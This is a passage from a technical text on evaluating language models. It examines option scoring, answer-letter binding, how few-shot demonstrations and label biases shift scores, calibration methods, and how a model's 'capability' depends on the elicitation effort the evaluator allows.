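With option scoring, an extractor can't miss an answer, and demonstrations also have less to fix. In the earlier plant question, a line break had a probability of 0.40 and "B", the most likely letter, only 0.09. Suppose demonstrations make each letter five times as likely, so that "B" has 0.45, "A" 0.25, "C" 0.15 and "D" 0.10. Greedy decoding now writes "B" instead of a line break, and the model gets the question right. Option scoring picks B with or without the demonstrations. The total probability of the letters rose from 0.19 to 0.95, but option scoring depends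 only on the ratios between them, which stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and colleagues observed something similar in their 2023 experiments on surface form competition. They used up to eight demonstrations and three prompt formats: the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, and the question with lettered options. More demonstrations put more probability on the listed options, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also calculated how closely the two were correlated across all these prompts:

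| Model | Type | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | base | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| OPT 30B | base | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.42 |
| GPT-3 davinci | base | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta | instruction-tuned | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | further trained | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

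A value of 1 means that prompts that led the model to put more probability on the valid options always gave higher accuracy, and −1 means that they always gave lower accuracy. For curie and OPT 30B, the prompts that led to the most probability on valid options tended to give the worst results.

The increased probability on the options may not have caused the lower accuracy. Curie and OPT did best when the prompt contained only the question, which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest is the format closest to ordinary next-token prediction. The lettered format also required the models to match each answer with its letter. Davinci's accuracy was much the same in every format, so the effect doesn't apply to all base models.

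For base models, one paper recommends leaving the options out of the prompt, scoring the text of each answer, and correcting for how common that text is. The correction divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question, so a phrase doesn't score highly just because it is common. For instruction-tuned models, the paper recommends lettered options and no correction. The advice for base models is based on three models from 2020 and 2022, and newer ones may handle lettered options much better.

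Demonstrations can still change a score under option scoring if they reduce a model's bias toward one label, as the random labels may have done on GSM8K.

### Scoring the letter or the text

A model that can answer the plant question with "carbon dioxide" may still fail to give the matching letter, "B". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced the term "multiple choice symbol binding" for linking an answer to its letter. A model with this ability should choose the same answer whatever order the options are in.

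To test symbol binding, an evaluator can present a question with its options in every possible order and calculate how often the model picks its most frequent choice. A model that always picks "carbon dioxide" scores 100%, while one that always writes "A" scores 25%, because each of the four gases is option A in a quarter of the orders. The test measures only consistency, so a model that always picks "helium" would also score 100%. The paper suggests that training on computer code helps with symbol binding, because code often uses a name or number to refer to an item in a list.

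Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, separated symbol binding from knowledge with an easy test. A typical question was "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colors, each labeled with a letter. The answer is in the question, so the model only has to find its letter. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions and averaged the results, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 25%.

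With three demonstrations, every model tested could write the correct color when the prompt had no lettered options. Most could also choose the right letter when it did. The lettered format must have caused the other models' errors, since they could write the color itself. Many models with perfect or nearly perfect scores on the color task did much worse on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. Trouble matching answers to their letters (symbol binding) therefore can't explain most of their errors on those benchmarks.

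Wiegreffe and colleagues also studied where in the network a model chooses the answer letter. They ran a model on two versions of a question, with the correct answer at A in the first and at B in the second. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the last token's internal state in the first run with the one from the second. In a 32-layer instruction-tuned Olmo model, doing this at layer 24 changed the answer from A to B. Later layers mainly increased the probability of the chosen letter. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, some models at first favored A, B, C or D and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers.

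*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats choosing an answer and producing its letter as separate stages. It discusses a hypothesis that a model first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then turns that position into a letter. If so, a model could choose the right answer but fail to produce the right letter.

Models learn symbol binding during training. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the color test on versions of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training and narrowed down when it learned the lettered format. The differences between its scores for the letters kept growing as training continued. Until a model learns to connect answers with letters, its score in the lettered format stays near chance, however much it learns about the subject. This may be why GPT-NeoX-20B did so much worse on ARC-Easy in the lettered format than in the cloze format.

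Demonstrations may raise a model's valid-answer rate to 100% while its accuracy remains at chance, because writing any answer letter is easier than finding the right one. An evaluator who checks only that the outputs are valid could wrongly conclude from the chance-level accuracy that the model lacks the knowledge.

The OLMES standard from Gu and colleagues deals with this by scoring each base model in both the cloze and lettered formats and keeping the better result. The cloze format can then measure the knowledge of small models, and the lettered format that of larger ones. The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied this rule to ten multiple-choice tasks.

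Keeping the better of two scores slightly inflates the result, because it favors lucky scores. If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions, the higher of two independent scores is about 0.8 points above chance on average. This is much smaller than the 46-point gap between GPT-NeoX-20B's two scores, but it matters when two models are almost equal. Keeping the better score can also mean comparing one model's score for letters with another's for answer texts, so it is useful to publish both.

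### Two sets of fixes

In *BOSE*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed an evaluation method for base models. They work at Ant Group, which makes the Ling models. For multiple-choice questions, they used the cloze format. For questions that need a written answer, they put worked examples in the prompt and replaced the usual instructions with two labels, "Problem:" and "Solution:". Generation stopped if the model wrote "Problem:" again.

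They compared this prompt with three others on five mathematics benchmarks and one logic benchmark. The "instruction" prompts told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the six base models:

| Base model | Instruction, zero-shot | Instruction, few-shot | Labels, zero-shot | Labels, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
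| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The large Llama model outscored the small one by only two points with the zero-shot instruction, but by more than 12 with labels and demonstrations. The best prompt raised the large Llama model's average by nearly 43 points but the largest Qwen model's by only 2, so a result from one family of base models may not hold for another. When the prompt used the instruction, demonstrations lowered the scores of both Qwen models.

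Better extraction explains little of the improvement. Luan and colleagues scored the outputs for three of the mathematics benchmarks with both the usual extractor and a language model judge. On CMath, a set of Chinese elementary-school problems, the gain from the zero-shot instruction to the few-shot labels was 32.9 points with the extractor and 31.2 with the judge. If we treat the judge as the fixed extractor in Lyu's definition, format gain was 5% of the total on CMath and 9% and 13% on the other two benchmarks. The few-shot prompt did lead the model to write more correct answers. It could have gotten the model to attempt the problems, shown it how to work through them, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

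Luan and colleagues also wanted scores that would be more useful during training. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models:

> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The team ranked six Llama base models by their scores, then ranked the instruction-tuned versions. On CMath, the two rankings agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs of models with the zero-shot instruction (τ = 0.47) and on 14 with the new prompt (τ = 0.87). Averaged over six benchmarks, τ rose from 0.41 to 0.78. On 16 of the team's own base models, which were probably much more alike, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.26. The new prompt therefore helped, but its scores were still a poor guide to which of those 16 models would be best after further training.

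They used the same measure to test whether scores rose steadily during training. For a 1-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the cloze format raised τ from 0.64 to 0.85, but on Minerva Math the new few-shot prompt made the scores less steady. A steady rise is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't prove that a score measures the intended ability, because a cloze score might partly reflect the model's general skill at predicting text, which also improves during training.

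Besides changing its prompts, the Ling team trained the model further to follow formatting instructions, which it still sometimes ignored after instruction tuning and preference training. *Every FLOP Counts* gives figures for this extra training, which used pairs of responses with identical reasoning but different formatting. Only the formatted parts counted toward the loss.

Scores rose on all seven reported benchmarks. The largest increase was on GaoKao, a test based on Chinese university entrance exams, where the score rose from 57.1% to 63.7%. The score on the MATH benchmark rose by only about half a point. Because the training pairs didn't differ in their reasoning, better formatting is the most likely explanation. If that is right, format errors were still lowering the model's scores by several points on some tests even after it had learned to follow instructions.

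## When examples lower the score or point to the wrong task

Demonstrations affect both the form of a model's answer and which answer it chooses, and sometimes they push it toward the wrong one. If three of the four film reviews in a prompt are positive, a model may call the next one positive too, even if it is lukewarm. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) calls this majority label bias, a preference for the answer that occurs most often in the demonstrations. It found two more biases in base models such as GPT-3. Recency bias favors answers near the end of the prompt. Common token bias favors answers that are frequent in the pretraining data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

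Majority label bias is partly sensible for a predictor of text. Someone who saw three positive reviews out of four, and knew nothing else about the mix, would expect the next to be positive with a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%, by Laplace's rule of succession. But the evaluator chose those four examples, so their proportions aren't evidence about the test set. Recency bias is harder to justify this way, because the order of independent examples shouldn't matter.

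In the earlier prompt about plants, the two demonstrations had the answers "C" and "A". Recency bias would favor "A", and the correct letter, "B", does not follow "Answer:" in either demonstration. Models can also prefer some option letters regardless of the demonstrations. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites evidence that a bias toward particular tokens is one cause of skewed choices in multiple-choice tests.

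### Measuring the bias with an empty question

*Calibrate Before Use* proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no additional training data. The evaluator leaves the demonstrations as they are but replaces the final input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference that the model now shows for one label must come from the prompt or from pretraining. Let cᵢ be the probability of label i after "N/A", and pᵢ its probability after the real input, with both sets rescaled so that the labels add up to 1. Then

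> answer = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ / cᵢ)

Suppose a prompt has mostly positive examples, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 when the input is "N/A". The table shows the correction for two reviews, using invented numbers.

| Input | p(positive) | p(negative) | p(positive) / 0.70 | p(negative) / 0.30 | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked my watch twice." | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.33 | positive | negative |
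| "A joy from start to finish." | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.50 | positive | positive |

With two labels, the correction only moves the cut-off, so the evaluator now counts a review as positive when the model gives "positive" a probability above 0.70 instead of 0.50. The same kind of shift could explain why random labels helped on the True/False tasks. Calibration can't change how a model ranks the reviews from most to least positive, so it doesn't help if that ranking is bad.

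The method also depends on "N/A" being neutral. If a model treats "N/A" as a slightly negative review, the evaluator will underestimate the bias toward "positive". A later method, domain-context calibration, uses random words from the task's own texts instead. According to *Calibration in Deep Learning*, both methods can estimate the bias badly when the task involves several sentences. Batch Calibration avoids artificial inputs by estimating the bias toward each class from a batch of real ones. But if most of the reviews in the batch really are positive, the method could count that as bias.

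*Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes a Chinese language model with 245 billion parameters, used a similar correction and also expanded each label into five synonyms to reduce the effect of how common any one word was. Together, these changes greatly improved accuracy on a two-class sentiment task. Demonstrations also raised accuracy on most of the other tasks, including a 15-class news task, but on Iflytek they lowered it almost to chance. The Iflytek task is to sort app descriptions into more than 100 categories, so even one example per category makes a very long prompt. The prompt's length may explain the failure, but stronger label biases with so many labels could also be the cause.

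### Copying the answer to a similar question

Suppose one demonstration is the question "Which gas do people take in to stay alive?", with the same four options as the plant question and the answer "A", for oxygen. The next question has almost the same wording and the same options, so a model that copies what followed the earlier text will answer "A" again. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this a copying effect, in which a model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the test input. This would also explain why ChatGPT lost so much accuracy when Long and colleagues gave it similar examples whose labels were wrong for the question.

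Contextual calibration won't detect this problem because it measures label preferences on the input "N/A", which doesn't resemble any one demonstration more than the others, so the preference for the copied label doesn't appear. *Z-ICL* instead replaced the labels in the demonstrations with synonyms, such as "great" for "positive". Because "great" is not an allowed answer, copying it adds less to the score of any allowed label under option scoring.

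### Bare answers and written reasoning

A one-letter answer suits the plant question, which needs no working, but arithmetic problems can take several steps. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which Leo finds 27 stones, gets 11 more from his sister and gives 13 to a friend. A model that writes out its steps can add 27 and 11, write "38", and then subtract 13 from a number that is already in the text. A model that answers immediately has to do both calculations before it produces the first token of the answer. Demonstrations that contain only a question and an answer make an immediate answer more likely, because they show no working.

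Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to include only material for American elementary schools. They then trained it further on chat data, so it was instruction-tuned. To measure the effect, they gave the model three demonstrations for each type of mathematics problem and varied only how the solutions were written.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on elementary-school problems | Average length of output (characters) |
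|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 352 |
| Solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 374 |
| Solutions with equations only | 17.0% | 99 |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 41 |

The demonstrations used the same questions in every condition, so the 27.6-point difference between ordinary sentences and bare answers comes from the style of the solutions. The model imitated each style very closely, and in two conditions this made its score much lower.

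The result for equations is more surprising, because equations do contain the intermediate results. Perhaps the words help the model keep track of what each number stands for, or perhaps the style of the equations was unfamiliar to it. Its chat training had included about 108,000 word problems with step-by-step solutions, and Li and colleagues wrote their prose examples to resemble the model's own style. The best demonstrations were therefore the ones that changed its behavior least, and they added only 2.8 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter reasoning from that of an unfamiliar style.

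Li and colleagues also replaced the examples with an explanation of how to solve that type of problem. This changed neither the form of the model's answers nor its accuracy. At least for this model, three examples had much more influence than several sentences of advice.

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in much larger models. The benchmark covers five tasks in 12 Southeast Asian languages, and one experiment compared prompts with no examples to prompts with three. Examples made results notably worse on mathematics and science. Han and colleagues hypothesize that their examples may have led the models to give short answers because they showed answers without reasoning. Their zero-shot prompts told the models to reason step by step. They didn't test examples with written reasoning, so this remains a hypothesis, though the LittleLearner results make it more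 credible. They don't describe any of the models they list as a base model.

In the same experiment, examples helped most models with question answering and summaries. Scores on these tasks depend on the form of the answer. For question answering, the models had to copy a phrase from a passage and were scored on how many words their answer shared with the correct phrase. In the main zero-shot tests, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8 out of 100 in English, compared with 87.9 for the best model, because it often paraphrased the passage. A few examples of short answers copied from passages could well correct this, and the task involves little reasoning that examples could suppress.

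Bare-answer examples can also make a model's valid answers less accurate while raising its overall score. Suppose a base model gives a valid answer to 50% of arithmetic problems and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. With three bare-answer examples, it gives a valid answer every time but gets only 45% right. The score rises by five points, and an evaluator may conclude that the examples worked. If the valid-answer rate had started at 70%, the same change would have lowered the score from 56% to 45%. In both cases, examples with full solutions might have brought the valid-answer rate to 100% without shortening the reasoning.

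### The same examples as text or as chat turns

The position of examples in the prompt can matter even when their content is suitable. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 models, all instruction-tuned, on the grade-school science questions of ARC-Easy. They combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options to make 16 versions of each prompt, and took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

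Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy fell from 88.5% without examples to 67.7% when Li and Ni put two solved examples before every question. The loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the wording of the instructions. Errors in extracting the answer can't explain the drop, because option scoring always returns a letter.

These prompts put the instructions, both solved examples and the new question in a single user message. Li and Ni then gave Llama the same two examples as earlier turns in a conversation, in which a user asked each question and the model answered with a letter. With the options in their original order, accuracy was 89% with chat turns and 67% with a single message. Both formats used the same example questions and answers, so the examples' content can't fully explain the difference. Li and Ni don't identify the cause. Chat training may have taught Llama to treat each message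 as one request, and the solved questions may have made it harder to identify the one to answer.

The effect isn't universal even among instruction-tuned models. Falcon3-3B barely changed when the examples moved from one format to the other. Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy was about 84% with two examples in the message and 85% with none. It trailed Llama by 3.8 points without examples but led by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings would give Qwen a 6.4-point lead, which doesn't match the result in either setting.

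Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found that changing the number of examples reversed the ranking in 16 of 270 pairs of models. Fifteen of those pairs included Llama-3.2-3B, which performed badly with the layout. They recommend comparing models separately in each setting and naming a winner only when both settings clearly favor the same model. They could name a winner for 221 pairs under that rule.

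For base models, it is probably still safer to present the examples as one continuous text than as chat turns. A base model may never have seen the markers that separate chat turns, whereas a series of solved questions is a familiar kind of document. Li and Ni tested no base models, so their results can't confirm that the continuous layout is safer.

### Adding more examples

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found that scores followed a less regular pattern than we would expect if examples mainly taught the task. In that case, accuracy should rise and then level off as an evaluator adds examples. They asked five commercially hosted models, none of them base models, to sort 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table gives each model's F1 scores, averaged over the four categories, on a scale from 0 to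 100. For each category, F1 combines the share of the articles the model put there that belong there with the share of the category's articles that the model found.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
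| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

One example was enough to improve Llama 3.1 8B's poor zero-shot score, but with eight examples nearly all of the gain disappeared. The largest Llama 3 model had the best zero-shot score of the five models and did worse with any number of examples. The improvements for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to be statistically significant with 200 articles.

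Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples lead the 70-billion-parameter model to deliberate instead of just naming the category, and that more examples bring it back to short answers. They don't test this, and label bias is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. With one to three examples, at least one of the four categories is missing from the prompt. Dwivedi and Soni also ordered the examples by category, so recency bias could favor whichever category came last. Each model's lowest or highest score could therefore depend on the particular examples as much as on their number. Testing several sets of examples of each size, in several orders, would have helped separate these effects.

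There are also problems with how they read the outputs. They allowed each model only 20 tokens, so a model that began with a sentence of explanation could run out before it named a category. This may have happened to Llama 3.1 8B when it was given no examples. Their original extractor supposedly missed the answer in a long sentence that ended with "World", but the code they print would have found the word, and the sentence is too long to fit into 20 tokens.

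The study's corrected extractor nearly always finds a category, but it takes the first category name in the output, capitalized or not. If a model wrote that an article was about "business leaders" and then classified it as World, the extractor would record Business. Some of the remaining errors could therefore come from the extractor rather than the model, even with a valid-answer rate of nearly 100%. The study is a good reason to test several numbers of examples, but it is weak evidence for any particular explanation of why the scores rise and fall.

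### Base models that do well without examples

Most of the losses described so far occurred in instruction-tuned models, which had already learned a way of answering that the examples could disrupt. Some recent base models have also learned such a way of answering. For example, demonstrations lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 base models with the instruction prompts that Luan and colleagues tested.

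In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that Qwen2.5-Math base models did better on mathematics problems when prompted with the problem alone than with four worked examples. The researchers suggested that the pretraining data might have included many questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the models would already be likely to follow a bare question with an answer. Examples in a different layout would then make the prompt less like the training text, whereas for most base models, examples make the prompt more like a quiz with answers.

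Memorization could also contribute. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem from MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word, but it couldn't do this for problems published after its release. If a model has seen a problem and its solution in pretraining, the problem alone may be the best cue for recalling the solution, and four unrelated examples could only interfere. Memorization is compatible with the explanation from Liu, Chen and colleagues, but it would make a high score without examples much weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

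But examples don't always harm Qwen base models. Luan and colleagues got their best scores from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B with worked examples, after replacing the instruction with simple labels. So the loss came from a particular combination of instruction and examples. An evaluator has to test a base model both with and without examples to find out which works better.

### Self-made labels that follow the wrong rule

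Examples can also lead a model to perform a different task from the one the evaluator intends. The risk is greatest when the model supplies the labels itself, as in the bootstrapping experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, because nobody checks which rule the labels follow.

Suppose a model has to label claims "True" or "False", and some claims read like a textbook while others read like a rumor. Before seeing examples, the model assigns 30% probability to the rule that "True" means the claim is correct, and 70% to the rule that "True" means the claim sounds authoritative. (These numbers are invented.) Most examples fit both rules, because textbooks are usually right. The rules disagree about a false claim in confident prose, which the model will probably label "True".

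If labels follow the actual rule 90% of the time, each example whose label fits tone but not truth multiplies the odds in favor of tone by 0.9 / 0.1, or nine. Two such examples raise the probability of the wrong rule from 70% to about 99.5%. Further rounds of bootstrapping make the labels more consistent with tone, not with truth. Testing whether the model can predict each label from the others won't reveal the problem, since tone is easy to predict. A logical check helps only when two contradictory claims both sound authoritative, because the model would then have to label one of them false.

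On the poems about the sun, the model's own labels were no more accurate than guesses, but labels based on a more noticeable feature, such as tone, could be even less accurate. If many false claims in the test were written confidently and many true ones sounded like rumors, a model that labeled confident claims as true could score well below chance while applying that rule almost perfectly.

Unbalanced classes cause a different problem, because the proportions of labels in the prompt can put the model's cut-off in the wrong place. In the mathematics test used by Shrivastava and colleagues, random labels with equal numbers of "True" and "False" happened to match the real proportions. But suppose only 10 of 100 claims are true, and a balanced prompt leads a model to label 50 of the 100 "True". Even if the model ranks every true claim above every false one, it mislabels 40 false claims and its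 accuracy is 60%. Always answering "False" would give 90%.

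## What it means to say that a base model can do a task

Whether a base model "can" do a task depends on how much help the evaluator gives it. In the earlier calculation with three kinds of document, an imaginary model answered "B" to the plant question 16% of the time with no demonstrations and almost 80% of the time with three, although its weights were the same. An evaluator who allows only the bare prompt will say that this model can't answer the question, while one who allows three demonstrations will say that it can. They don't disagree, because they are setting different limits on effort.

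### Capability relative to effort

We can put the limit into the definition. Let E be the set of procedures that the evaluator allows, meaning the prompts, the number of samples and any further training. For a model M and a task T,

> capability(M, T, E) = max over e in E of accuracy(M, T, e)

For the plant question, the highest score from any procedure in E is 0.16 if E contains only the bare prompt and about 0.80 if E also contains prompts with up to three demonstrations. Adding procedures to E can raise this maximum but never lower it, so "the model can't do this" is always a claim about a particular E. A low score from one procedure is an elicitation failure if another procedure in E would have given a high score, and indicates a missing capability if none would.

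The evaluator has to choose E carefully, because with a generous enough limit the definition no longer distinguishes models that can do the task from models that can't. If the prompt contains the answer, any model that can copy scores 100%. Sampling causes a similar problem on multiple-choice questions. If the evaluator draws ten samples and counts the question as solved when any of them is right, the imaginary model's chance of success on the bare prompt is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%, while a model that picks letters at random has a chance of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Training is the hardest case, because the Ling team's extra training on formatting taught a model how to present answers, but training on thousands of correct solutions could teach it the task itself.

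*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines capability by the average score over a range of questions and prompts, which must be significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. Suppose a model scores 20% with nine prompts and 80% with a tenth. Its best score is 80%, but its average is 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The average is a better guide to what a user will get from a prompt written without much thought, while the best score better reflects what the model has learned, provided that the evaluator chooses the prompt using a separate set of questions.

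The same paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the network's internal states as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This is an odd place to draw the line for base models, because if a model knows the answers but needs a little training to stop writing exam headers, its knowledge would count as absent.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers the probability that a model solves a single problem, rather than a whole task. It sets one threshold near zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves the problem reliably. Many problems lie between the two. The plant question with a bare prompt would be one of them, and a yes-or-no verdict would hide the most useful fact about it, the 16% probability of success.

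### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have a similar problem with people, and since the 1960s they have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence so that it doesn't presuppose human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, suspecting that a model with a good score has no real competence but seldom suspecting that a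 model with a bad score has more than it showed.

They describe three kinds of cause that can hide a competence:

- The test may require something besides the ability of interest, such as giving an explicit verdict on a sentence's grammar. Psychologists call this an auxiliary task demand.
- The model may not get enough computation, as when a prompt leads it to answer without writing out its steps.
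- Another process in the network may interfere. Small transformers trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) can contain a general method for adding and still get new sums wrong, because memorized answers get in the way.

This list is useful, but "ideal conditions" leaves open the same question as E does. If any failure can be blamed on an auxiliary demand, no failure counts against a model. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute of this kind about letter puzzles, on which models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. One side concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes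 or from other parts. The criterion is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which parts produce the successes, and researchers usually don't know this for a large model.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a more practical approach, treating the probabilities a model gives to strings as its competence and its response to a prompt as its performance. This works well for grammar but less well for facts, because string probabilities also depend on how common a wording is, as in the example of "USA" and "U.S. of A."

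### Task demands and small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. They used 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measured four abilities in two ways each:

| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands |
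|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the next digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle | Write the answer | Compare the correct answer with the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability after the passage |
| Judging grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

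For the abilities scored by accuracy, they measured the gap in log odds. If p is the accuracy with a given method,

> demand gap = log(p_low / (1 − p_low)) − log(p_high / (1 − p_high))

where "low" and "high" refer to the demands. A small model with 60% and 20% would have a gap of 1.79, and a large one with 90% and 80% a gap of 0.81 (these figures are invented).

The gap shrank as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the puzzles, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answers. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. On both tasks the easier method gave better results earlier, so an evaluator who used only the harder one would have concluded that the ability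 appeared later than it did.

Guessing could explain part of the gap on digit patterns and puzzles. A model that knows nothing will get about half of two-way choices right but will almost never write the right answer by luck. If it scored 50% on the choices and 1% on the written answers, its gap would be 4.6, even though it has no hidden ability. Small models are the most likely to have a gap for this reason. On the puzzles, they gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but much more to other answers.

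The grammar test doesn't have this flaw, because guessing gives 50% with either method. This makes it the cleaner evidence, even though its p-value is the highest of the three. Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored at about chance when asked to judge sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and generally did better when Hu and Frank compared the sentences' probabilities. But they tried only one wording of the question and no demonstrations, and a few solved examples might have closed much of the gap.

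### People who practiced and models that didn't

Demonstrations made this kind of difference in a 2023 case study by Andrew Lampinen, which Millière and Rathkopf recount. Earlier researchers had compared people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In the constructed example "The farmer that the dogs that the cat fears chase runs," the last verb has to agree with "farmer", near the start of the sentence. People did better than the models, which could suggest that the models had not learned how nesting works.

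But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no preparation. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

In terms of the definition, the earlier comparison used a larger E for people than for models. Lampinen's version is fairer, although a few examples in a prompt differ from a training session with feedback, and either could teach something new as well as explain the task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns about a related double standard, in which researchers attribute people's mistakes to performance but treat a model's mistakes as evidence against its competence.

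A base model may fail to answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a false-belief test, which asks what someone with mistaken information will think or do. A base model that can't respond in the test's format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

### Is a base model trying to answer?

All of this assumes that there is a hidden ability for a better test to reveal. Chan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2025, question whether an evaluator can treat a base model's output as an answer at all. Their argument has these steps:

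1. Training rewards a base model for predicting plausible text, whether or not the text is correct.
2. Plausible text includes wrong answers that somebody wrote on purpose, for example to explain a common mistake.
3. A wrong output therefore need not be a failed attempt at the right answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason.
4. Instruction tuning trains the model for a different goal. Findings about base models therefore need not hold for tuned ones.

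They illustrate the last step with an image classifier trained to tell benign tumors from malignant ones. If it also predicts patients' gender, but less accurately for older patients, it doesn't follow that a classifier trained to predict gender would have the same bias.

Step 1 accurately describes the training loss, but it doesn't follow that correctness is only a by-product. Unlike the tumor classifier, which never had to predict gender during training, a base model has to predict many correct answers, because people mostly write down answers they believe to be right. Wherever the correct answer is the most likely next text, predicting it lowers the training loss. Chan and colleagues accept that pretraining data contains good reasoning, but reply that nobody deliberately removed the bad reasoning. The bad reasoning makes the training signal noisier, but a model can still learn from a noisy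 signal to be right most of the time.

Step 2 is also true, but how much it matters depends on how often deliberate mistakes occur, and Chan and colleagues give examples without a rate. Suppose that 10% of the documents that fit a prompt give a wrong answer on purpose. A model that knew the answer would still assign most of the probability to the right one, and greedy decoding would choose it. Base models probably fail to answer much more often because they produce blank lines, further questions or boilerplate, which an evaluator can see in the output. Deliberate mistakes can be visible too, if the scoring program checks the explanation after the answer letter.

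So step 3 is right that a wrong output need not be an attempt, but it doesn't show that most wrong outputs aren't attempts.

### Two circuits that look like logic

The experiment with Ann's lunch and Sam's dinner was meant to show that even correct outputs can mislead. Chan and colleagues start from two circuits, parts of a network that earlier researchers had linked to a particular behavior. The first finds the names in a text, suppresses the one that has already occurred twice and outputs the remaining name. The second is an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence the way it continued before. Together they would produce "Sam", because "Ann" has been repeated, and then "made dinner", because those words followed "Sam" earlier.

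Let P stand for "Ann had lunch" and Q for "Sam made dinner". The same two circuits would then produce all of these:

| Prompt | Continuation | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| If P, then Q. P. Therefore, | Q | yes |
| Either P or Q. Not P. Therefore, | Q | yes |
| If P, then Q. Q. Therefore, | P | no |
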